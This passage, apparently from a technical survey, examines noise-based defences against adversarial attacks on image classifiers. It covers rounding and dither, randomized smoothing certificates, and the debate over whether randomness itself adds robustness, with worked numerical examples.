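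The even spread does not hold in flat areas. A clear sky at 100 rounds to 102 everywhere, and rounding removes a change of 4 in either direction. But a sky at 92 rounds to 85, and every pixel the attacker raises by 4 rounds to 102 instead. An attacker who knows the levels can tell in advance which pixels are worth changing.

Coarser rounding removes the attacker's change from more pixels, but it enlarges the changes that remain and damages the picture. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, measured the effect on DINOv2, a widely used image encoder. Its accuracy on unattacked pictures fell from 95% to 86% with three levels per colour, and to 62% with two.

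Quantization noise is deterministic, despite its name. Rounding the same picture always gives the same result, so a vote over many copies is pointless. Engineers call the error noise because they can treat it as random when they don't know the exact voltage. Rounding removes the useful gradient, which BPDA replaces with the gradient of a smooth function. Sitawarin and colleagues put a smooth function into the defence itself, so they attacked an approximation of colour rounding.

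### Dither

A defender can make rounding random by adding noise first, a technique called dither. The simplest version adds a random number u, drawn evenly from −Δ/2 to Δ/2:

x′ = Δ · round((x + u)/Δ).

With dither and 16 levels, a pixel at 100 becomes 102 in 15 draws out of 17 and 85 in the other two, so its average is exactly 100. If the attacker raises the pixel to 104, it becomes 102 in 15 draws out of 17 and 119 in the other two, which averages exactly 104. Dither therefore preserves the attack at each pixel, on average over the draws, whereas plain rounding preserves it only on average over many pixels. In the linear model, a defender who averages many dithered copies gets back the result for the unrounded picture, including the effect of the attack.

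Dither also adds noise. Over all brightness values, the typical error grows from Δ/√12 to Δ/√6, or from 4.9 to 6.9 steps at 4 bits. A pixel halfway between two levels gets the most noise, and one already on a level, such as a black pixel, gets none.

Dither makes rounding easier for an adaptive attacker to handle. The gradient of any single draw is still zero, but the average output equals the input. A stand-in that returns its input unchanged therefore has exactly the same slope as the average pixel value. With plain rounding, the same stand-in gives only a rough approximation of the slope.

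Quantization can leave as few as two levels. *Substance or Style* (2023), a study of what image embeddings reveal about a picture, includes a "random dithering" that compares each pixel with its own random threshold and makes it black or white. *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (Zhang and Liang, 2019) randomizes the levels too. It adds Gaussian noise to the picture, picks some pixels at random, adds noise to their colours, and reduces the whole picture to the resulting palette. Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which Belousov and colleagues test as a defence, passes each pixel's rounding error on to neighbours it hasn't yet processed, with no randomness.

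### The six noises compared

These six noises are not a standard list, and published sets of defensive transformations differ widely. The Barrage of Random Transforms uses 25 transformations, according to *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022). The seven noises in Sitawarin and colleagues' pool are Gaussian, Poisson, speckle, uniform, salt, pepper and "erase", which blacks out a random box. They class colour rounding as lossy compression. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2018) studied colour rounding alongside JPEG compression, a smoothing method and image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches. *Anti-Adversarial Input with Self-Ensemble Model Transformations* (Rounds, Henry and Duskin) uses the word "noise" for random cropping, JPEG compression, blur and a matrix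 approximation of the picture, none of which is among the six.

The choice of noise may matter little. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, concluded that all the input perturbation defences they compared, random or deterministic, were equally effective. Attacks built against one also worked against others, so an attacker needed to know only that the defender was perturbing the input. They tested convolutional networks, so their findings may not apply to the many current encoders that are transformers.

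In the table, "additive" means that the software adds a random number that doesn't depend on the image. The last column shows how the output responds to a tiny change in a pixel when the attacker holds the random draw fixed. Shot noise is hard to differentiate this way because such a change usually leaves the photon count the same. An attacker can instead use x + n·√(x/λ), with n drawn from a standard normal distribution, which has the same mean and spread as shot noise and a usable gradient. All entries describe the noise before clipping.

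| Noise | Physical source | Formula | Additive? | Depends on brightness? | Random? | Useful gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Sensor electronics, heat | x + n | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shot | Random arrival of photons | k/λ, with k from Poisson(λx) | No, redraws the value | Yes, grows with √x | Yes | Only with a stand-in |
| Speckle | Interfering waves from a rough surface | x + xn | No, multiplies | Yes, grows with x | Yes | Yes |
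| Impulse | Defective pixels, transmission errors | 0, 1 or x | No, replaces | Size of the jump does, position doesn't | Yes | Yes, on pixels not replaced |
| Periodic | Electrical interference | x + A·sin(…) | Yes | No | Only in up to four numbers | Yes |
| Quantization | Conversion to a limited number of levels | Δ·round(x/Δ) | No, rounds | Yes, on the distance to the nearest level | Only with dither | Only with a stand-in |

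## What can be proved about noisy predictions

Noise leaves most of an attacker's change in place, but when a model's predictions on many noisy copies of an image are counted as votes, the vote shares can change only gradually as the image changes. Randomized smoothing uses this property to produce a certificate, a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the label of a particular image.

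### From votes to a certificate

The method starts from a base classifier f, which can be any program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as CLIP choosing among class names. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to the image plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

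1. Run 100 noisy copies through f and take the most common label, A, as a guess.
2. Run 100,000 fresh copies and count how many receive label A.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound on pA, the true probability that f labels a noisy copy A. The bound exceeds the true value at most once in 1,000 runs.
4. If the bound is above one half, return A together with a radius R. Otherwise, abstain.

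The second step needs fresh copies because the most common label in a small sample is often slightly overrepresented in it. Using more copies also tightens the lower bound on pA. The bound is only 77.5% if 90 out of 100 copies receive label A, but 89.7% if 90,000 out of 100,000 do.

The theorem then gives the radius:

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

Here pB is the probability of the runner-up label, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

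R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The smoothed classifier gives label A to every picture whose Euclidean distance from this one is less than 0.64. In practice, Cohen and colleagues set pB to 1 − pA, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). With the lower bounds above, the radius is 0.63 for 100,000 copies and 0.38 for 100.

A defender usually receives a picture that someone may already have attacked. The certificate still helps because the distance between two pictures is the same measured from either one. If the received picture has a radius of 0.64 and the attacker's change was smaller than that, the original lies within the radius and g gives it the same label. That label can still be wrong if g misclassifies the original.

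### Why the theorem holds

With two classes, the argument is geometric. The noisy copies of an image x form a round cloud centred on x, and an attack δ shifts the cloud by δ. The defender knows only that a share pA of the original cloud lies in the region where f predicts A. A guarantee must therefore hold for the worst possible region, the one that contains a share pA of the original cloud and as little as possible of the shifted one.

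The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, identifies that region. It consists of the points that are most likely under the original cloud relative to the shifted cloud. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. After the shift, its share of the cloud is

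Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the attack. The share falls to one half when the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, at ‖δ‖ = σΦ⁻¹(pA). In the example, an attack of length 0.5 leaves label A with at least 61% of the votes.

A linear classifier has this kind of flat boundary, so the certificate gives the true distance to it. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no method can certify a larger radius for any model from vote shares alone, since f might have the worst-case boundary.

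The certificate applies only to the vote, not to the label of a single noisy copy. In the example, a single noisy copy of the unattacked picture gets the wrong label 10% of the time. After an attack of length 0.5, this may rise to 39%, and an attacker who can resubmit the picture can keep trying until the label is wrong. A defender who runs only one copy also cannot estimate pA and so does not know these odds.

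With σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per picture for a vote over 100 noisy copies, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. Their statistical test abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make the system abstain, even within the certified radius, by pushing a picture towards a tie.

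### How far a certified radius reaches

A change of 8/255 to every value of a 224 × 224 colour photograph has a length of 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2, which is 19 times the radius of 0.64 in the example. A change of length 0.64 spread evenly over the photograph moves each value by 0.42 of a step on the 0 to 255 scale. Image files store whole steps, so the certificate doesn't cover even a one-step change to every value. It does cover larger changes to fewer values, such as 163 steps on one value or 5 steps on each of 1,000.

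To certify a length of 12.2 with the same vote share, the defender would need σ ≈ 9.5, almost ten times the whole range from black to white. Greater agreement among the copies can't make up the difference, because even if all 100,000 receive the same label, the lower bound on pA is 99.993%, which gives a radius of 3.8σ, or 1.9 at σ = 0.5. Certifying the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, which has a length of 6.1, would take more than 10³⁴ copies at σ = 0.5.

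Larger pictures don't solve this either. Cohen and colleagues point out that they tolerate stronger noise because a network can average over neighbouring pixels, which show much the same thing. If the picture is four times as wide and high, σ and the radius can also be about four times as large, but the length of a 4/255 change to every value grows by the same factor.

### Impulse noise and erased pixels

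*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends the reasoning to any noise by measuring how much the noisy copies of two images differ. If the noise makes the two images identical in a share s of draws, f gives them the same label in those draws, so no class probability can differ between them by more than 1 − s.

Suppose impulse noise replaces each pixel with probability p, and the attacker has changed k pixels by any amount. With probability p^k, the noise replaces all k of them and leaves no trace of the attack. Any class probability therefore moves by at most

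1 − p^k.

At p = 0.05, changing a single pixel could change a probability by as much as 0.95, so the bound can't certify any prediction. No better bound exists for a pixel that isn't black or white, because its value remains visible in 95% of the noisy copies. At p = 0.9 with three changed pixels (k = 3), the bound is 1 − 0.729 = 0.271, so a top class with a probability above about 77% is certified to stay above one half. At this noise level, the bound can certify predictions against changes to at most six pixels, because p⁷ is less than one half.

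Levine and Feizi (2019) apply this reasoning in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. They keep a fixed number of randomly chosen pixels and mark the rest as missing. On ImageNet they kept 1,000 of 50,176 pixels, or 2%. The smoothed classifier was right on 61% of pictures, against 76% for the same kind of network on whole pictures, and the median certificate covered 16 changed pixels. All 16 are marked as missing in about 72% of the copies, so the top class again needs to win roughly 77% of the copies.

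The marker for missing pixels makes a large difference. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) replaced pixel values with random ones rather than marking them as missing, so the network couldn't tell which values were real. Its median ImageNet certificate covered one colour value of one pixel. Levine and Feizi encode "missing" as a combination of inputs that no colour produces, although mean grey worked almost as well on CIFAR-10. By this reasoning, salt-and-pepper specks are a worse choice, because pictures also contain real black and white pixels.

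### Dither and uniform noise

Dithered rounding has a similar proof. With 16 levels, the rounding step Δ is 17/255, and the defender can add any of 17 whole-number offsets before rounding. If the attacker changes one value by 1/255, the rounded result differs for exactly one of the 17 offsets. If all 17 versions of a picture receive the same label, changes totalling 8/255 across the picture can alter at most 8 of the votes, leaving at least 9 for the original label.

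For continuous dither, the probability of any class changes by at most the total change to the image divided by Δ, so the certificate covers a total change of Δ(pA − ½). With Δ = 17 steps of 1/255 and pA = 0.9, that is 6.8 steps, whereas an attack that changes every value by 4/255 makes a total change of about 600,000 steps.

The proof doesn't require independent offsets for different pixels. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) uses this to replace random sampling with a short, complete list of cases. The method splits the brightness range at a random threshold and replaces each value with the middle of its interval. One shared random number sets all the thresholds, so it is possible to run every case and get an exact certificate with no chance of error. On CIFAR-10, at the strongest noise tested, this took 0.41 seconds per picture, compared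 with 13.44 seconds for sampling with uniform noise. It certified 36% of pictures against a total change of up to 4.0 on the 0 to 1 scale, compared with 27% for uniform noise. A total of 4.0 still averages only a third of a brightness step per value.

Lee and colleagues derived the same limit on total change for uniform noise without rounding. They also give its certificate for a per-pixel budget, where the shape of the noise greatly affects what can be proved. At pA = 0.9 on a 224 × 224 photograph, uniform noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 certifies about 0.0015 of a step per value, while Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation certifies 0.42 of a step. In Malik and colleagues' tests on CLIP, however, the two kinds of noise behaved alike.

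### Noise that depends on brightness

Suppose the defender gives each pixel value its own Gaussian noise level σᵢ, fixed in advance. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, prove that the label is safe as long as

√(Σ (δᵢ/σᵢ)²) < Φ⁻¹(pA).

The change to each pixel is measured relative to the noise on that pixel, so the pixels with the least noise have the least protection. In Euclidean distance, the radius is the smallest σᵢ times Φ⁻¹(pA). Speckle at σ = 0.2, for example, gives noise of 0.10 on mid-grey pixels and 0.02 on dark ones. An attacker who changes a single mid-grey value must then shift it by at least 33 steps to overturn a 90% majority, while 6.5 steps may be enough on a dark value.

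Real speckle and shot noise are harder to certify because the attacker's change also alters the noise level. Speckle leaves black pixels unchanged, so a network could in principle detect a brightened one in almost every noisy copy, and no certificate is possible for a picture with black pixels. Shot noise allows a small certificate because a faintly lit pixel sometimes receives no photons. At λ = 60 and pA = 0.9, the certificate covers a total brightening of about 2.5 steps across all the black pixels.

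Adding Gaussian noise restores a certificate if the defender adds it before any other noise. Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows f itself to be random, so any later noise, rounding or clipping counts as part of f. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.04 followed by speckle therefore has the full certificate for σ = 0.04. In a camera the order is reversed, with read-out noise coming last.

### Sine waves and plain rounding

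The argument about shared thresholds doesn't hold for additive noise. Levine and Feizi's 2021 paper gives a counterexample in which the same random number is added to two pixels, so the difference between them never changes. The classifier outputs "yes" if the first pixel is more than 0.4 brighter than the second. An image with values 0.8 and 0.2 therefore always gets "yes", and one with 0.6 and 0.4 always gets "no". Changing each pixel by only 0.2 moves the share of "yes" votes from 100% to zero.

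Sine-wave noise with four random parameters has the same weakness on a larger scale. Its possible patterns fill only a tiny part of the space of pictures, and almost any attack lies outside that part. The noisy copies of the original and of the attacked picture then don't overlap, so even if the model gives every noisy copy of one the same label, that guarantees nothing about its labels for the other. A narrow guarantee might still hold against attacks that resemble the wave.

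Plain rounding isn't random, so there is no vote share to calculate a radius from. A defender also can't rely on it to remove every change, because almost every photograph contains some values that the attacker can push across a boundary between levels.

### Models that can read noisy pictures

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but one that fails on noisy pictures yields a small radius or a wrong label. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a 224 × 224 photograph has a typical length of 194, about 300 times the certified change in the example. Cohen and colleagues note that photographs this noisy have almost no overlap with natural ones, so training only on clean pictures does not prepare a network for them. They therefore trained the base classifier on pictures with the same noise.

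*Denoised smoothing*, by Salman, Sun and colleagues, avoids retraining by placing a noise-removing network in front of an existing classifier. The two together count as f, so the theorem still applies. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the system labels correctly with a radius of at least the stated length. For a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 with no denoiser, it was 32% at a radius of 0.25 and 4% at 0.5. With a denoiser trained for that network, it rose to 50% and 33%. A denoiser trained without access to the network reached 48% and 31%, so the method also works for a commercial service whose model is secret.

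Better denoisers soon became available in diffusion models, image generators that learn by removing Gaussian noise. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier and trained nothing new. A diffusion model expects a picture scaled by √α and noise of variance 1 − α, where α depends on the step of the process. The defender picks the step at which

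σ² = (1 − α)/α

and multiplies the noisy picture by √α. Carlini and colleagues apply the denoiser once instead of running the hundreds of steps used to generate an image. This is cheaper and also more accurate, probably because the full process invents detail that can change what the picture shows. Certified accuracy at 0.5 reached 71.1%. At a radius of 3.0 it was only 13.1%, below the 23.4% of the best specially trained model in their comparison.

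### Certified accuracy and its cost

Certified accuracy is easy to misread on its own. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that a classifier that always returns the same label has a valid certificate of any size for every picture. The paper also illustrates how much the proof matters by comparing Gaussian smoothing on CIFAR-10 with a certificate based on differential privacy, a theory that limits how much a random output can reveal about its input. Both models had an ordinary accuracy of about 81%, but Gaussian smoothing certified 75.75% of pictures at a radius of 0.05, while the other method certified 51.65%.

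The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, at four radii.

| Work | Method | Clean accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Training on noise | 44–67 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Salman and colleagues | Trained denoiser | 38–60 | 33 | 14 | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | Diffusion denoiser | 60–83 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

Each row uses the best noise level for each radius, so no single system achieves all the figures in a row. Even the largest radius, 3.0, is slightly smaller than a change of 2/255 to every value.

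Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, improved on Carlini and colleagues' results by 5.3 percentage points on average, and by up to 11.6 at larger radii. They trained one network to give similar embeddings to a picture and its noisy versions, then to label them. The network needs no separate denoiser, so running it takes about 85 times less computation than the diffusion-based methods. One of those methods, DensePure, took up to 52 minutes to certify a single ImageNet picture using 10,000 noisy copies.

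Computing time remains the main practical obstacle to certification. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify the 50,000 ImageNet test pictures, with 100,000 noisy copies of each, at more than 1,500 GPU-hours, and proposes a second model that estimates the radius directly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. It reports certifying 81.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures as safe against a total change of 3.0 under uniform noise, while the best earlier method in its comparison certified 29.2%.

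That jump calls for caution. Uniform noise must have a standard deviation of at least 1.73 to certify a total change of 3.0. In Levine and Feizi's experiments, a network given noise of about that strength labelled only 73% of unattacked pictures correctly. The newer network may be better, or the linear approximation may tolerate noise that the real network can't. Unless the approximation's error has a proven limit, the result is an estimate and not a certificate in Cohen and colleagues' sense.

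*LipNeXt* (2026) argues for abandoning sampling. It builds networks of up to a billion parameters whose design limits how fast the output can change, which gives certificates with no chance of error. *LipNeXt* also argues that even a 0.1% error rate rules out smoothing where security is critical, and that lowering the rate takes many more copies. The second point seems overstated, because in the worked example, going from one error in a thousand to one in a million with the same 100,000 copies shrinks the radius only from 0.632 to 0.628. The objection to the amount of computation those copies require is stronger.

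### Noise chosen for each image or pixel

A single noise level suits some pictures better than others. Weak noise preserves accuracy but limits the radius, while strong noise allows a larger radius but reduces accuracy. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, let the system choose a level for each picture, though an attacker might change that choice. They proved that the certificate still holds if the chosen level is the same for every picture within the radius, and checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

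To meet this condition, the system runs randomized smoothing twice. The first vote chooses the noise level and certifies that choice, and the second labels the picture. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two. On CIFAR-10, certification with 10,000 noisy copies took 22.58 seconds per picture, against 14.07 for ordinary smoothing. On ImageNet, the system certified 60.6% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. It beat an earlier adaptive method at the first two radii. In the same tests, ordinary diffusion-based smoothing with σ = 0.5 did better at those radii, certifying 64.4% and 52.4%, but certified nothing at 2.0.

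Hong and colleagues go further and choose a noise level for every pixel of every picture. A small network takes each picture as input and produces both the levels and an offset, a fixed pattern added to the picture along with the noise. They report 62% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, 58% at 1.0, 50% at 2.0 and 38% at 3.5. On CIFAR-10 they report 65% at a radius of 2.25, compared with 23% for the best earlier method in their comparison. The extra network increases the time per picture only slightly, from 27.09 to 27.43 seconds on four V100 GPUs.

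These figures don't describe a deployable defence, because Hong and colleagues compute the noise levels and the offset from the clean picture, then hold them fixed while the attacker changes the picture. They discuss this choice and prove that the certificate is valid under it. But a real defender receives only the attacked picture, for which the small network may produce different noise. The offset is a particular concern because, when computed from the clean picture, it could contain information about the correct label that the attacker can't change. Sun and colleagues' first vote is meant to solve this problem, and Hong and colleagues' method has no equivalent.

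Two simpler versions in the same paper avoid the problem because they use the same noise pattern for every picture. One puts weaker noise in the centre and stronger noise at the edges, and the other learns a single pattern for a whole dataset. The learned pattern increased certified accuracy only modestly at a given radius, and the hand-made one reduced it on CIFAR-10.

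## Why noise protects less once a model has learned to ignore it

Certificates are largest for models that give the same label to nearly every noisy copy of a picture. For noise defences that rely on confusing the attacker, Gao and colleagues argue that this kind of agreement removes the protection. They call a model F invariant to a defence t if

F(t(x)) = F(x) for every picture x and every random draw of t.

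A model that is invariant to the noise gives every picture, including attacked ones, the same label it would give without the defence, so the defence does nothing. Designers still make their models more invariant, because noise lowers accuracy and they recover it by training on noisy pictures or by voting over predictions on several noisy copies. Gao and colleagues conclude that the protection seen before this recovery comes from errors the noise causes, and that it fades as those errors become rarer.

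### An example with one number per picture

Their example reduces a picture to a single number x. Two equally common classes follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at −1 and +1. The undefended classifier predicts the class from the sign of x. The attacker can move x by up to 0.5, always towards the other class.

Without a defence, the classifier gets Φ(1) = 84.1% of points right before the attack and Φ(0.5) = 69.1% after it, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. A point stays correctly classified under attack only if it lies more than 0.5 on the correct side of zero.

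The defender now adds noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. This moves the class centres to 0 and 2 and widens both curves to a standard deviation of √2. The boundary at zero cuts the lower class in half, so the classifier gets 50% of that class right and 92.1% of the other, or 71.1% overall. Under attack, the class accuracies fall to 36.2% and 85.6%, or 60.9% overall.

Training on noisy points moves the boundary to 1, midway between the new centres. Clean accuracy rises to Φ(1/√2) = 76.0%, and 63.8% of points are still classified correctly under attack. If the defender then takes a vote over many noisy copies, the refitted boundary cancels the shift in the mean, so the vote gives the same results as the undefended classifier, as in the earlier linear example.

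The table also gives the share of unattacked points on which the defended and undefended classifiers agree, which is how Gao and colleagues measure invariance. All figures are percentages.

| Stage | Agreement | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, points first classified correctly | Robust accuracy, all points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |
| Noise added | 75 | 71.1 | 85.7 | 60.9 |
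| Boundary refitted | 82 | 76.0 | 83.9 | 63.8 |
| Majority vote | 100 | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |

The noise seems to help only in the fourth column, which excludes points that were misclassified before the attack. Out of 1,000 points, the undefended classifier gets 841 right before the attack, which then causes it to misclassify 150 of them. With noise, the classifier gets 711 right, and the attack changes 102 of those to wrong answers. Fewer change because fewer were right to begin with, and the classifier ends with 609 correct, compared with 691 without noise. By the usual measure, adding noise makes the classifier less robust, and refitting and voting reverse that loss.

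Even the 85.7% is generous, because Gao and colleagues' formula uses the same noise draw before and after the attack. If the defence draws fresh noise each time, some points classified correctly at first are later misclassified by chance, and the figures for the two noisy stages drop to about 75% and 72%, well below the undefended 82.2%.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Gao and colleagues prove a theorem based on this example. They keep the same classes and noise but raise the attacker's budget to 1. As the boundary k moves from 0 towards 1, agreement and clean accuracy strictly increase, while robust accuracy, as they define it, strictly decreases. Robust accuracy falls from 70.4% to 65.8% over this range, and a vote with enough copies lowers it further to 59.4%, the undefended value.

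The choice of budget matters a great deal here. For the stage before the vote, robust accuracy is

[Φ((k − 1)/√2) + Φ((1 − k)/√2)] / [Φ(k/√2) + Φ((2 − k)/√2)].

The two terms in the numerator always add up to 1, so exactly half of all points survive the attack wherever the boundary is. The fraction falls only because its denominator, which is twice the clean accuracy, grows. By the usual measure, then, the theorem describes a defence that lowers clean accuracy without changing accuracy under attack.

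Against a stronger attacker, with a budget of 1.5, 30.9% of all points survive without a defence, 39.1% with noise, 36.2% after refitting and 30.9% after the vote. Noise now helps by the usual measure, and invariance removes the gain, as Gao and colleagues predict. The attack has pushed most points across the boundary, so random displacement moves more points back to the correct side than to the wrong one. All four figures are still below the 50% that a classifier would score by ignoring x and always answering "+1". This case is the closer match to tests in which an undefended network gets almost every answer wrong under attack and noise restores some correct ones. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, however, so luck alone would recover very few correct answers, and a large recovery there needs another explanation.

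The theorem also relies on noise that shifts the mean. With zero-mean noise, the boundary at zero is already the best one, so refitting changes nothing, and the only remaining effect comes from replacing a single noisy copy with a vote over several. Gaussian, shot and speckle noise have zero mean before clipping. Impulse noise and clipping shift average brightness, so refitting the model can help.

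### What changes in a deep network

No useful classifier can be fully invariant to Gaussian noise. Such noise can in principle turn any picture into any other, so a model that ignored every draw would give all pictures the same label. Invariance is therefore a matter of degree, and it may differ between clean and attacked pictures. Designers train models for invariance on clean pictures. If a model's predictions are stable under noise on clean pictures but not on attacked ones, the noise changes mainly the wrong predictions. Gao and colleagues leave this possibility open, advising future designers to look for randomness whose effect "only applies to adversarial inputs".

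A non-linear model on the same line shows how this could happen. Suppose the model correctly answers "+1" for everything above zero, except in a faulty pocket between 0.6 and 0.7. It classifies a point at 1 correctly, but an attacker who can move the point by up to 0.5 can put it in the pocket, at 0.65. With zero-mean Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3, the model classifies 85% of the noisy copies of the attacked point correctly, compared with 93% for the clean point. An attacker who knows about the noise does best by moving the point to 0.5, where the model still classifies 84% of copies correctly. A majority vote over many copies therefore gives the correct answer every time. The vote removes the effect of the faulty pocket, which Gao and colleagues' linear example did not have.

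An adaptive attacker would look for a wider pocket, which noise can't erase as easily. Gao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 networks suggest that both mechanisms are at work. At σ = 0.25, a network not trained on noise resisted 98.9% of targeted attacks but labelled only 14.7% of clean pictures correctly. After training on noise, it still resisted 70.5% of the attacks.

Certificates also remain valid under this argument, because errors caused by noise can only lower certified accuracy. In the linear example, a certificate covers only robustness the undefended classifier already had. A deep network trained on noise may have a different decision boundary, so its certificate can cover robustness the original network lacked.

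The same question arises for DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to a picture and removes it with a diffusion model. Gao and colleagues compare adding the noise to the same step in their example, and removing it to refitting the boundary. They expect a perfect denoiser to leave no protection, which follows if "perfect" means that the denoiser returns the picture exactly as it arrived, with the attack still in it. A denoiser that instead returns a natural-looking picture might remove the attack along with the noise. Gao and colleagues could not settle this by experiment because attacking one batch of eight CIFAR-10 pictures took several hours on their hardware.

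### Whether a random classifier can beat every fixed one

Gao and colleagues' argument concerns one way of using randomness, whereas Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied random classifiers more generally in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They treated attack and defence as a game and proved that for any fixed classifier, some random classifier performs better. Their random classifier reached 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked pictures. But Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, report that existing methods for building classifiers that pick one of several networks at random had proved more vulnerable than first claimed.

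Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that Pinot and colleagues' proof assumes a regularized attacker, who is penalized for changing images. For the usual attacker, who can change an image only up to a set limit, they proved the opposite when there are only two classes: for every random classifier, some deterministic one does at least as well.

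The proof compares the random classifier with fixed classifiers, each of which answers 1 whenever the random classifier's probability of answering 1 exceeds a threshold α. Suppose the correct label is 0 and the attacker can raise that probability to at most 30%. The random classifier then errs 30% of the time, while a fixed classifier errs only if its α is below 30%. Picking α at random between 0 and 1 therefore also gives a 30% chance of error. Over all pictures, the random classifier's error rate is at least the average error rate of the fixed classifiers. The best threshold does no worse than that average, so the fixed classifier that uses it errs no more often than the random one.

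For noise added to the input, the fixed classifier is a vote whose threshold may differ from one half. In the worked example with a budget of 0.5, the ordinary vote beats a single noisy copy by 69.1% to 63.8%. With a budget of 1.5, the ordinary vote loses by 30.9% to 36.2%. The theorem still guarantees that a better fixed classifier exists, but in this case its threshold is so extreme that it always gives the same answer, which makes it useless.

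A designer who can't build the best fixed classifier may still gain from mixing several imperfect ones. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give the exact condition, using a gap they name after the game matching pennies. For each image, the gap is the share of classifiers that an attacker can fool one at a time minus the largest share that a single change can fool together. The mixture's error rate under attack is the average error rate of its members minus the average gap. In one of their examples, the best linear classifiers fail on a third of the data under attack, while an even mixture of two of them fails on a quarter.

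Each draw of noise also shifts the model's decision boundary, which in effect creates a slightly different classifier. A linear model's boundary keeps its direction when it shifts, so one change to the image fools every version and the gap is zero. A curved boundary can have weak spots in different directions for different draws, so the noise can still add some protection. Gao and colleagues similarly suggest choosing at random among models that don't share weaknesses.

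With more than two classes, a random classifier can do better than even the best fixed one. For example, suppose an attacker can turn any two of three pictures, showing a cat, a dog and a fox, into the same in-between picture, but not all three. A fixed classifier has to give each in-between picture one label. If it answers "cat" for both of the cat's in-between pictures, the attacker can make it misclassify the dog and the fox, so it can protect at most one of the three animals. A classifier that flips a coin between the two candidates is right half the time for every animal. The example doesn't work with two classes, because two of the three pictures would share a label.

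Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, constructed several data distributions in which randomness significantly reduces the lowest achievable error. They also identified three conditions that data must meet for randomness to help. Ordinary photographs probably seldom meet them at a perturbation budget of 4/255, since hardly any picture is that close to both a cat photograph and a dog photograph. Networks fail at this budget because of flaws that a better deterministic network could in principle avoid.

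### Replacing random noise with fixed noise

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, tested whether randomness itself makes noise defences more robust. They compared defences that add random noise with versions that reuse the same noise patterns for every picture, attacking both with PGD on CIFAR-10. For randomized smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once each prediction was a vote over about five noisy copies of the picture, so the protection came from combining copies rather than from randomness.

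DiffPure is a partial exception to this conclusion. Under attack, it classified 88% of images correctly with random noise but 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and three matched the random version. Lucas and colleagues credit the denoiser with most of the protection. The 21-point gap between random and fixed noise could be a real benefit of varying the noise, or the attack may have worked poorly against noise that changed from step to step.

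Random answers also help an attacker who keeps resubmitting the same picture, because a fixed defence would give the same answer every time. Lucas and colleagues found that repeated attempts weakened randomized smoothing even when each vote used 100 noisy copies.

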